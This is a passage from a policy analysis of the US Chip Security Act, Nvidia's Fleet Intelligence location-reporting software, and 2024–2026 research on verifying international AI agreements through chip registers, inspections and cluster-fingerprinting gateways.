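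By July 2026 the dispute had widened beyond the security of one chip. When members of Congress sought to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Polling of the American public covers export controls better than kill switches. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports an online survey of 1,023 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Two-thirds thought that keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries should take priority over faster innovation, while 21% preferred innovation. On sales of advanced chips, 64% wanted restrictions when national security required them, and 25% wanted to maximise exports.

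The wording of the questions probably contributed to these large margins. Few people would oppose a restriction described to them as necessary for national security, and the questions omitted the drawbacks that Nvidia emphasises. Someone who wants to keep chips from an adversary might support a location check but oppose a switch that could turn off a hospital's computers. To measure such differences, a pollster would have to describe and ask about reporting, licence expiry and remote shutdown separately.

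## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software, 2025–2026

Between May 2025 and June 2026, the sponsors of the Chip Security Act rewrote it so that an exporter might be able to comply without using any feature of the chip. Nvidia, whose trade association opposed the bill's mandates, meanwhile built software that reports where its chips are. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to run the software.

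### The bill of May 2025

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025, a week after Cotton introduced his in the Senate. The House bill's sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats, including Foster, whose own plan had included a boot lock.

The bill covered the chips and computers in the main export-control entries for AI hardware, with no exception for gaming cards. Like the Senate version, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licensed exporters would also have to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering.

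Commerce would then have a year to study stronger mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing. Shavit had designed snapshots and training transcripts for that task in 2023, and its inclusion was the closest the bill came to the original purpose of hardware-enabled mechanisms. The study was meant mainly to help enforce export controls, but the same research could have supported a treaty.

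The bill also allowed, but did not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, much like the registers that Shavit and CNAS had proposed.

Chip makers would get little in return. According to the bill's opening statement, the mechanisms might allow "increased flexibility in export controls". Commerce would have to report on possible ways to relax the controls, but it would not have to adopt any of them, whereas CNAS had wanted the government to promise market access in advance.

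In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that officials and industry explore using new and existing location verification features to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. The plan did not recommend requiring these features, but the bill's supporters have relied on it ever since. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, Huizenga said that it "directly supports" the plan's recommendations, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

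### Audits, company statements and pings

By mid-July 2025, a draft before the U.S. House of Representatives listed on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to an electronic location check. An amendment at the end of August would have extended the main deadline from 180 days to a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It was a first, unsuccessful attempt to add the measure to the annual defence bill.

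The committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in the smuggling case. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42–0. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, in which individual votes are not counted, but also described bipartisan support.

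Huizenga revised the text again in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which was meant for the next defence bill. The main changes were:

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Some reliable way to check whether it has gone to a forbidden country | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
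| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Required if an exporter learns of a problem | Required if a check fails to clear a chip | Commerce may require them if a check fails to clear a chip |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years | Due within two years |

The 2026 texts let Commerce choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism". The June amendment defines them as follows:

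- *Audits.* Someone periodically visits the approved site or takes an inventory there.
- *Company statements.* A company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips.
- *Pings.* These are the timed location checks that Brass and Aarne had proposed.
- *Other methods.* Commerce can accept anything that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

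The "attestations" in the bill are statements made by companies. They are not remote attestation, because the chip does not have to sign anything.

Of the location checks, only pings must use the chip's hardware, and they may need no more than software and the private key that many AI chips already have. An audit needs a person who can count servers, much like the inspections that CNAS recommended in 2023. The June amendment also says that it does not direct Commerce to require any location check that needs physical changes to a chip. The act would therefore be a hardware-enabled measure only if Commerce chose to make it one.

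Letting Commerce choose is useful because some buyers are much riskier than others. The June amendment allows different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could accept a statement from Microsoft about a data centre in Ireland but demand pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia.

The Supermicro case shows that an American headquarters does not guarantee honesty. However, the amendment accepts an American company's statement only if the company keeps secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. That would exclude a server maker that ships its machines to buyers. The wording is less clear about the other organisations that Commerce may consider reliable, because the conditions mention only American companies and their subsidiaries.

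The June amendment covers only products designed or marketed for data centres and leaves out general-purpose processors and most network switch chips. It also drops workload verification, which checks what chips compute, from the list of methods that Commerce must study. Commerce could still examine it under a clause that covers "any other method".

### A stricter report and a narrower target

The committee text was stricter than the original bill in one respect. The May 2025 bill would have required an exporter to report a problem only after getting credible information about it, and a smuggler who unplugged a chip might leave no such information. The committee text would require a report to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for repairs, so a chip that stopped responding would also lead to a report.

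The reporting requirement was probably the bill's most useful provision for enforcement. The June amendment left it to Commerce's discretion by changing "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include".

The target also narrowed. The original bill required reports about chips that had gone to the wrong user, even within the right country. Under the later texts, the test is whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. A Malaysian company that secretly handed its chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia could pass that test.

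The amendment gives Commerce more power to collect information for its chip record. The original bill let it demand details only from companies with an export licence. The June version extends this to anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips. A good record could reveal a change of user that a ping would miss, but the bill still doesn't require Commerce to keep one.

### The industry's case

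The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The objection does not fit the committee text very well, because audits and company statements are neither new nor infeasible. It is stronger against mandatory pings, which no government has used to enforce an export control.

Foster disputed it even for pings. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and was describing a private conversation, so this account would be weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia had already released software that does much of what the bill's supporters wanted, which makes the account more plausible.

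The association and Nvidia could both be right, because they may have been answering different questions. Nvidia can plausibly locate a cooperative customer's chips, but no one has tested whether a location check would still work after smugglers had spent money trying to defeat it. The association also represents other companies, whose chips may lack the necessary security features.

Every version of the bill says that the required mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. This limits the risk that Commerce would demand something impossible from chip makers, but it also ties the first round of requirements to the technology available that day. If a better location check appeared six months later, Commerce might have to wait for the later round of studies before requiring it.

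The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, to pay ten more employees at BIS. It also estimated that the bill's mandates would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive.

The budget office's figure in the second finding covers the cost of giving information to Commerce, but not the cost of adding a security mechanism to a chip that needs an export licence. Nobody has a right to an export licence, so the office does not count the conditions for getting one as mandates. The industry could therefore accept the estimate and still argue that the bill was expensive.

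The ten employees would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. They would cost about $2.4 million a year, less than a quarter as much as the inspection programme that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023. Companies would therefore have to do most of the audits and pings themselves, and BIS would depend on what they reported.

The association's older worry, that foreign buyers will avoid American chips that report on them, influenced the June amendment more visibly. Commerce would have to assess foreign AI chips every year. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with foreign chips that lacked such mechanisms. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed supporting figures.

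This is a reasonable answer to the argument about lost sales because it lets the government change course if buyers do switch to Huawei. It also gives chip makers a reason to argue every year that they are losing sales, but a few customer complaints should not be enough, since all the conditions must hold.

Other opponents, including Tiahrt (2026) in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that Congress should pass the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) without measures that could harm the AI chip industry. Tiahrt is a former Republican member of the House, so the disagreement was partly within the party that sponsored the Chip Security Act.

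### Critics who wanted a stronger bill

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, read the committee text in November 2026 and found it too weak and too slow. One complaint was that the text requires only "periodic" audits. An owner that knows the date in advance can move chips before the auditors arrive, or borrow some to fill the gaps. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason, and Shavit's design relied on random ones.

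The criticism is fair, although Commerce could still require surprise visits under the word "periodic." Even predictable audits would improve on a single check after delivery. The smuggler who sent 2,400 chips to China after an inspection in Malaysia would have had to explain their absence at the next audit. But copied serial numbers could still fool an auditor who only reads labels.

Rehman's other main complaint concerns the deadlines, which the blog post attributes to pressure from industry. If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, the latest permitted dates would be:

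1. *29 July 2027:* Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it intends to require.
2. *27 September 2027:* It publishes draft rules for comment.
3. *31 December 2027:* It issues the final rules, and newly exported chips must comply.
4. *31 December 2028:* It finishes its first study of stronger mechanisms.
5. *31 December 2030:* Its time to require any of the mechanisms from that study runs out.

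The change from 180 days to a year matters because the stock of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI recently estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. If that rate held for the year after the act passed, the world would add about as much capacity in the extra six months as it had on the day of passage. Many of those chips would stay in the United States, where the act does not apply. Exported ones would come under the rules only if someone later moved them to another country or transferred them within the same one.

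However, Commerce has not written rules like these before, and a hurried version could produce thousands of false alarms. Commerce can also act before these deadlines. Rehman therefore urged Americans to press it to do so, which seems more realistic than reopening the text in the last weeks of negotiation. Rehman also wanted the chip record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

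### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's software began as an optional service, which the company described in December 2025, for customers who manage large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program sends measurements such as power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, and any errors to an online portal hosted by Nvidia, where the customer can look for failing parts or wasted capacity. Nvidia said that the program could not change a GPU's settings, and repeated that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

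Reuters reported that month that the software could also estimate a chip's location from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software would use the chip's confidential-computing features, which include remote attestation, and would be available first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia now calls the tool Fleet Intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it combines these communication times with other data from the servers to assess whether chips are where they should be.

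On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites in person and was creating a chief compliance officer post.

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the announcement came shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared in Congress. The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted to show lawmakers it was acting on smuggling, though it does not show whether the company hoped to prevent a legal mandate or shape one.

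Customers can see their own GPUs on the portal. Nvidia presumably has access to the location results too, since it hosts the portal and runs the servers that time the replies. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify their products' identity and location "for BIS audits", which suggests that BIS officials would see the evidence during audits rather than through a constant feed.

A foreign cloud company might worry more about the software's other measurements than about revealing its country, because a record of how busy thousands of GPUs are and how much power they draw could reveal a good deal about its business. Researchers want similar measurements to recognise training runs. Nvidia collects them for maintenance, however, and its agent runs on the owner's server, so the readings would be poor evidence against an owner willing to falsify them. The signed location replies should be harder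 to fake, as long as the chip's private key stays secret.

Fist and Grunewald modelled two smuggling routes in 2025, and the requirement addresses only the one through foreign cloud companies. A shell company that calls itself a university supplier or an engineering firm would not have to install anything.

The rule would cover a cloud company like Megaspeed, but in November 2026 the tool still reached only 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 chips. Even if each of the 100,000 GPUs were as fast as five H100s, together they would provide less than 2% of the world's AI computing power.

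Nvidia can probably enforce the rule against companies that want more chips, because it can refuse to supply them. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so customers have little financial reason to refuse it. A smuggler who already has enough chips in China could remove the software agent, leaving only the missing reports as evidence.

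The rule also weakens Nvidia's argument that phone-tracking features are different because they are optional, since Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for a foreign neocloud. The rule does not affect Nvidia's objection to kill switches, because the tool only reports, but the industry will now find it harder to argue that customers will not accept compulsory reporting.

The Chip Security Act would go further than a voluntary programme of this kind, although such a programme could make a law seem unnecessary. The act would apply to AMD and other American chip designers and cover buyers other than neoclouds, and Nvidia could not abandon it when sales were weak or political attention moved elsewhere. Fleet Intelligence might also affect what the law requires, because it already runs on 100,000 GPUs and would be an obvious starting point if Commerce has to use techniques that are feasible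 when the act passes.

### The defence act

Supporters wanted to attach the bill to the annual defence act because Congress passes one nearly every year, while a separate bill can wait indefinitely for a vote. Chow reported that lawmakers tried again in July 2026. The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, negotiators were still discussing the chip provisions.

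Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. His support mattered because his committee is responsible for export controls in the Senate, and he could have objected to negotiators settling the matter in that bill. Congressional leaders agreed that month to attach the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to pass the combined bill, and the president had to sign it.

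The White House had helped with the bill but had not clearly endorsed it. Huizenga said in March that the administration had given technical assistance on the text, and Representative John Moolenaar, another Republican sponsor, said that the bill advanced President Trump's AI Action Plan. Both had an interest in presenting the bill as the president's policy. Agencies often help to draft bills that a president has not endorsed, and the plan's recommendation to "explore" location verification is also consistent with leaving the matter to Nvidia.

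Enforcement will depend on which version the final text follows. Under the committee's version, every chip that a check does not clear must be reported to BIS. Under the June amendment, Commerce could choose not to require those reports, and could waive the mechanisms entirely if certain conditions are met.

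## Treaty verification research after the turn, 2024–2026

Research on treaty verification continued during the turn to export controls, but its methods changed. Shavit's 2023 design and the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) both rely on a processor to monitor its owner. By 2026 some researchers had concluded that no rival state would trust such a processor, and were designing simpler equipment for the cables around it.

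### The MIRI and Oxford reports

In November 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They imagined a bilateral deal in which the US and China check each other's compliance and either government could put its full resources into cheating. They considered how to find AI chips, how to show that known chips are not part of a large training run, and how to confirm that inspectors are testing the same model the developer uses.

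They proposed compute accounting as a way to rule out a large training run. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million of them, the other 200,000 could perform at most 1.4 × 10^24 operations. At that rate, the unexplained hours would take almost six years to add up to a possible violation of a 10^26 limit, but less than a month under the 10^24 limit in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

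Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods needed years of research, and they suggested using physical access in the meantime. Inspectors could enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras without any new technology, so willing governments could start immediately. Whether this is feasible depends mostly on how much intrusion states will accept.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, asked which agreements states could verify already and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. The 27 authors, led by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

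- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover that secret work too.

They reached these judgements:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
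| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Under their route to regulating data centres, states would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and build a separate one, checked by both sides, that could examine an owner's records without revealing them. The separate data centre resembles Shavit's neutral cluster. The five-year estimate is their own judgement and assumes that governments pay for a serious programme.

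The two reports are not independent. Scher co-wrote both, and Aarne, who worked on CNAS's secure chips research and on FlexHEG, co-wrote the Oxford report.

The same month, Baker and four co-authors published *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Some use the chips, some use equipment outside them, and some rely on people who work with them. A state that found a flaw in one layer would still have to get past the others. One layer taps the data centre's network cables, an approach that other researchers developed further in 2026.

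### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale:

- *Currently deployable:* a working prototype or product exists.
- *Near-term:* the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.
- *Requires R&D:* it is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- *Speculative:* it is a concept without a clear way to build it.

Ansari then judged how well each mechanism suited domestic regulation, a bilateral deal, a treaty with its own inspectorate, and voluntary action by companies. On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches are all central to Ansari's treaty and require R&D. A system in which several governments must approve a training run before it starts is speculative. Ansari concluded that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

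This is true of tools that establish what a chip has computed, but much less so of tools that find and count chips. Ansari also rates chip registers, power monitoring, on-site inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment highly for a treaty, and versions of all four are deployable or near-term. The four resemble methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses. Krawec (2026) examines those methods one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, made without tests or an expert panel.

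Ansari also argues that time is limited, because governments can require a feature in new AI chips only while a few allied countries make nearly all of them. Ansari expects Chinese chipmaking and better methods of training AI across distant sites to erode this power by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. On CNAS's timetable, work that began in January 2027 would make secure chips widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, which is probably too late in the pessimistic scenario but early enough in the optimistic one. These scenarios are a reason to start soon, but they don't establish whether there is enough time.

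### Chips that nobody declared

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reached a different conclusion in *How to Catch a GPU* about where a treaty would fail first. They divided enforcement into three jobs: tracking new chips, preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, and finding undeclared chips. They then asked how each job changes as violations require less computing power.

Some researchers expect tracking of new chips to be reliable, because a handful of companies make the essential components. They also think inspectors can control monitored chips, because inspectors could cut the power to any data centre whose operator failed to prove compliance. Small hidden data centres are much harder to find than large ones.

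A satellite can recognise a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single public experiment, and intelligence agencies may do better. The table combines their description of each size with a calculation of how long the chips would take to reach two possible limits, at a third of their peak rate:

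| Hidden H100s | What a satellite might see | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Under 2 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6 months | 48 years |

How serious the problem is therefore depends on the training limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 operations, in MIRI's example agreement, to 10^27. One hidden container could exceed the lowest limit in six months, while 10,000 hidden H100s would need almost five years to exceed the highest. The container would also violate MIRI's separate rule that inspectors must monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, but inspectors would have to find the container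 to enforce that rule.

An owner who deliberately disguised a data centre could hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Public data linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and they guess that a more thorough search would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

The two papers agree that inspections are possible now and that the concentrated supply chain makes chips traceable, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not use Ansari's scale. They differ somewhat on power monitoring. Ansari rates it as deployable for rough detection, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a steady 10-megawatt load could come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The papers differ more on the weakest point of a treaty, which for Ansari is proving what known chips have done.

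Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known chips partly because they count a complete shutdown as a solution. A shutdown would stop a violation, but few governments would agree to turn off a data centre whenever inspectors were unsure. They also leave out how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. A treaty that let most AI work continue would need the evidence that Ansari finds missing, even if inspectors could reliably find hidden chips.

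### Why a rival would not trust the chip

Shavit warned in 2023 that a chipmaker could build a hidden mechanism into its chips to help its own government cheat. American export officials can set that risk aside for Nvidia's chips, but under a treaty it would concern Chinese inspectors checking Nvidia's chips and American inspectors checking Huawei's.

Taking chips apart might not reveal whether they had been tampered with. In 2026, Ilhan and colleagues reviewed ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, and concluded that none was sufficient by itself against a highly capable adversary. A factory could make changes too small for most inspections to find, and nobody could undo those changes after the chips were installed.

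Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their design, first published in April and posted as a conference paper in June, leaves the AI chips unmodified and records everything that enters or exits the cluster. The owner could still run a secret job, but would have trouble getting the results out.

### How cluster fingerprinting works

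The design places a gateway between the cluster and the outside world:

1. All data entering or leaving the cluster passes through the gateway in small packets.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's address label that a sender can choose freely, because the owner could hide a message there.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it hard to hide a message in their timing.
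4. It calculates a fingerprint of the contents of each group of packets, and sends the inspector only the fingerprints.
5. The owner stores the full data. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner loads the matching prompts and answers into a separate secure facility.
6. The facility runs the declared model on the same prompts. If this produces the same answers and the same fingerprints, the owner's record was accurate.

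An inspector who verifies enough of the record could conclude that the chips had little time left for undeclared work. Compute accounting uses the same reasoning, but here the owner cannot rewrite the record afterwards. With 3,200 random checks, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported 0.1% of the records, whatever the size of the cluster.

The values that the gateway writes in step 2 have to be random, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. If the owner picked 1011 and the inspector picked 0110, the device would write 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101.

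The owner might also worry that the gateway is sending the inspector more than fingerprints. The design therefore includes a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two. It contains no processor, so it cannot run a hidden program. One beam goes to the inspector and the other to the owner, who recalculates the fingerprints and confirms that the beam carries nothing else. The inspector uses other splitters to check the equipment the owner controls. Each side can therefore rely on its own computers and on simple optical parts that both can examine.

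The fingerprints could still reveal private data if each covered too little text. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so an inspector could fingerprint every one in advance and look up any answer sent one token at a time. An inspector with a bitcoin-mining chip might be able to guess a realistic passage of up to seven tokens within a month. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or calculating each fingerprint over many packets.

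### What the team has measured and what it has not

Nobody has yet built the gateway. The team's only reported test was a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. The team estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering customers at full speed would send out about 320 gigabits a second, some 8,000 times as much.

Other researchers have built faster devices that rewrite traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and the team calculates that one programmable chip costing about $4,000 could fingerprint 410 gigabits a second. In the worst case, the owner would have to store 1.26 million terabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The design looks affordable, but its security is untested.

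The largest known leak is in the model's answers. When the secure facility repeats a calculation, small rounding differences can change which words the model produces, so the inspector has to accept answers that do not match exactly. An owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

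An owner could also send a message by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, but this would carry only about 1,250 bits a day. At that rate, sending out the same model would take about 18 million years.

The remedy is to make the repeated calculation match the original exactly. Some software already does this when the chips and settings are identical, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published tools for it in 2026. An inspector could then reject any answer that differed at all, but would need the same kind of chip, or an exact software imitation of it, to repeat the calculation.

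Other weaknesses lie outside the gateway. The owner might send data out by radio, through the power lines or through changes in heat, so the building needs guards and sensors. The design does not limit hidden messages coming in, and it cannot find an undeclared data centre. It is also weak against secret work with a very short result, since a model might spend weeks testing a weapon design and then need to send out only "yes" or "no".

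Cankaya's later working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, fits the gateway into a larger system. Separate computers in the secure facility would repeat the same checks and compare their results, so neither side would depend on a computer made by the other. Cankaya would treat any chip made abroad as untrustworthy even after inspection, and wants equipment that governments could install within weeks or months.

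Cankaya also argues that counting the operations in a training run is not enough, because a treaty might allow only approved models or ban certain uses of them. Inspectors would then need evidence about individual pieces of work. This is much more ambitious than a limit on training and would produce many more mismatches to explain, whether from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. Excusing every mismatch would let cheaters pass off violations as faults, but the treaty would soon collapse if governments treated each one as a violation.

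*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a MIRI prototype of a simpler method that also works outside the chip. It restricts the network connecting groups of chips, much like RAND's fixed set. The prototype withstood basic attempts to get around it, including the DiLoCo training method, although the team acknowledged that it was unrealistic in several ways.

Equipment outside the chip also weakens Ansari's argument about time, because governments could install a gateway around chips already in use, including Huawei's, without controlling chip manufacturing. Ansari's 20 mechanisms do not include such a gateway.

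### Whether export checks prepare for a treaty

Treaty researchers would like to reuse the checks that chip makers and governments may build for export controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggested in May 2025 that location checks could eventually support international agreements. IAPS made the argument more generally in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, first published in August 2026 and reissued in September. The paper describes ten checks that could start within about a year, and IAPS argues that using them for export controls would test tools for later AI agreements.

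Export checks would give inspectors realistic practice against smugglers who try to deceive them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the accused set up dummy servers with copied labels, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. IAPS therefore advises inspectors to confirm that the machines work and to check everyone's credentials in advance. Export checks would also show how often honest owners fail them, which would help address Cankaya's concern about false alarms.

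Better verification tools can also make an agreement more likely. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

But one government imposes an export rule, while a treaty has to convince two governments that distrust each other. The checks would need substantial changes:

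| Check | As IAPS describes it | What a treaty between rivals would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Chip makers such as Nvidia run the servers | Servers and chip keys that both sides can trust |
| Random return of a chip | The owner sends it to a US embassy or office within a day or two | A neutral site, and the same duty for American owners |
| On-site inspection | US officials or auditors they approve | Inspectors from both sides, and protection for secrets |
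| Audit of computing used | A cloud company reports totals from its own records | Evidence that the company's government cannot falsify |

IAPS concedes that most of its checks rely partly on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can accept that weakness because it can investigate a company it suspects and refuse its next licence. A treaty partner has no such power over another state, and would have to assume the other state was helping its companies cheat.

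Export checks also do not cover chips that stay in the United States or those that China makes for itself, which would be the main subject of any agreement between the two countries. Officials could therefore run location checks in Malaysia for years without learning whether the US military would accept them in its own data centres.

Reusing the equipment would be harder than reusing the procedures. The FlexHEG team hoped to reuse the equipment, but Petrie and colleagues noted that no international body would have monitored the manufacture of hardware installed under export rules.

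Export controls may also affect whether a treaty is possible. Scher and Thiergart argue that by concentrating chips in fewer countries, the controls reduce how many governments have to take part. But the controls also encourage China to build its own supply, and Beijing has already cited American tracking proposals as a reason to distrust Nvidia's chips. The argument that export checks are practice for treaty verification is therefore fairly strong for inspectors' skills and chip registers, but weak for the central problem of proving to someone who distrusts a chip's maker what the chip computed.

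### The 2026 calls for pacing

Treaty research has had no government customer since Shavit's paper. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies tried to change that with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

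In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving the government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The US could enforce all of this at home through people and laws, without new hardware.

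On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

These appeals have increased political interest in verification, but there is still little sign that any government is ready to adopt the tools. BIS could write researchers' designs into its own rules, whereas the letter's signatories and Guterres can only ask governments to act. Four days before Guterres spoke, President Trump told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Neither the US nor China signed the Paris Call, an AI safety declaration that six countries and ten companies made earlier that month.

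Verifying pacing would also require different evidence than verifying a limit on training. To verify a 90-day wait, inspectors would have to know whether a developer was already using its new model for research. A gateway at the edge of the cluster might miss this, because AI agents could run experiments on nearby chips for weeks and send very little data out of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps for the cables inside the cluster, which could record more of that activity.

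Guterres's deadline leaves much less time than the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues thought necessary to verify rules on data centres. A framework agreed by November 2027 would have to begin with chip registers, inspectors and cameras. A gateway might be added later if someone built one and let experts attack it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.
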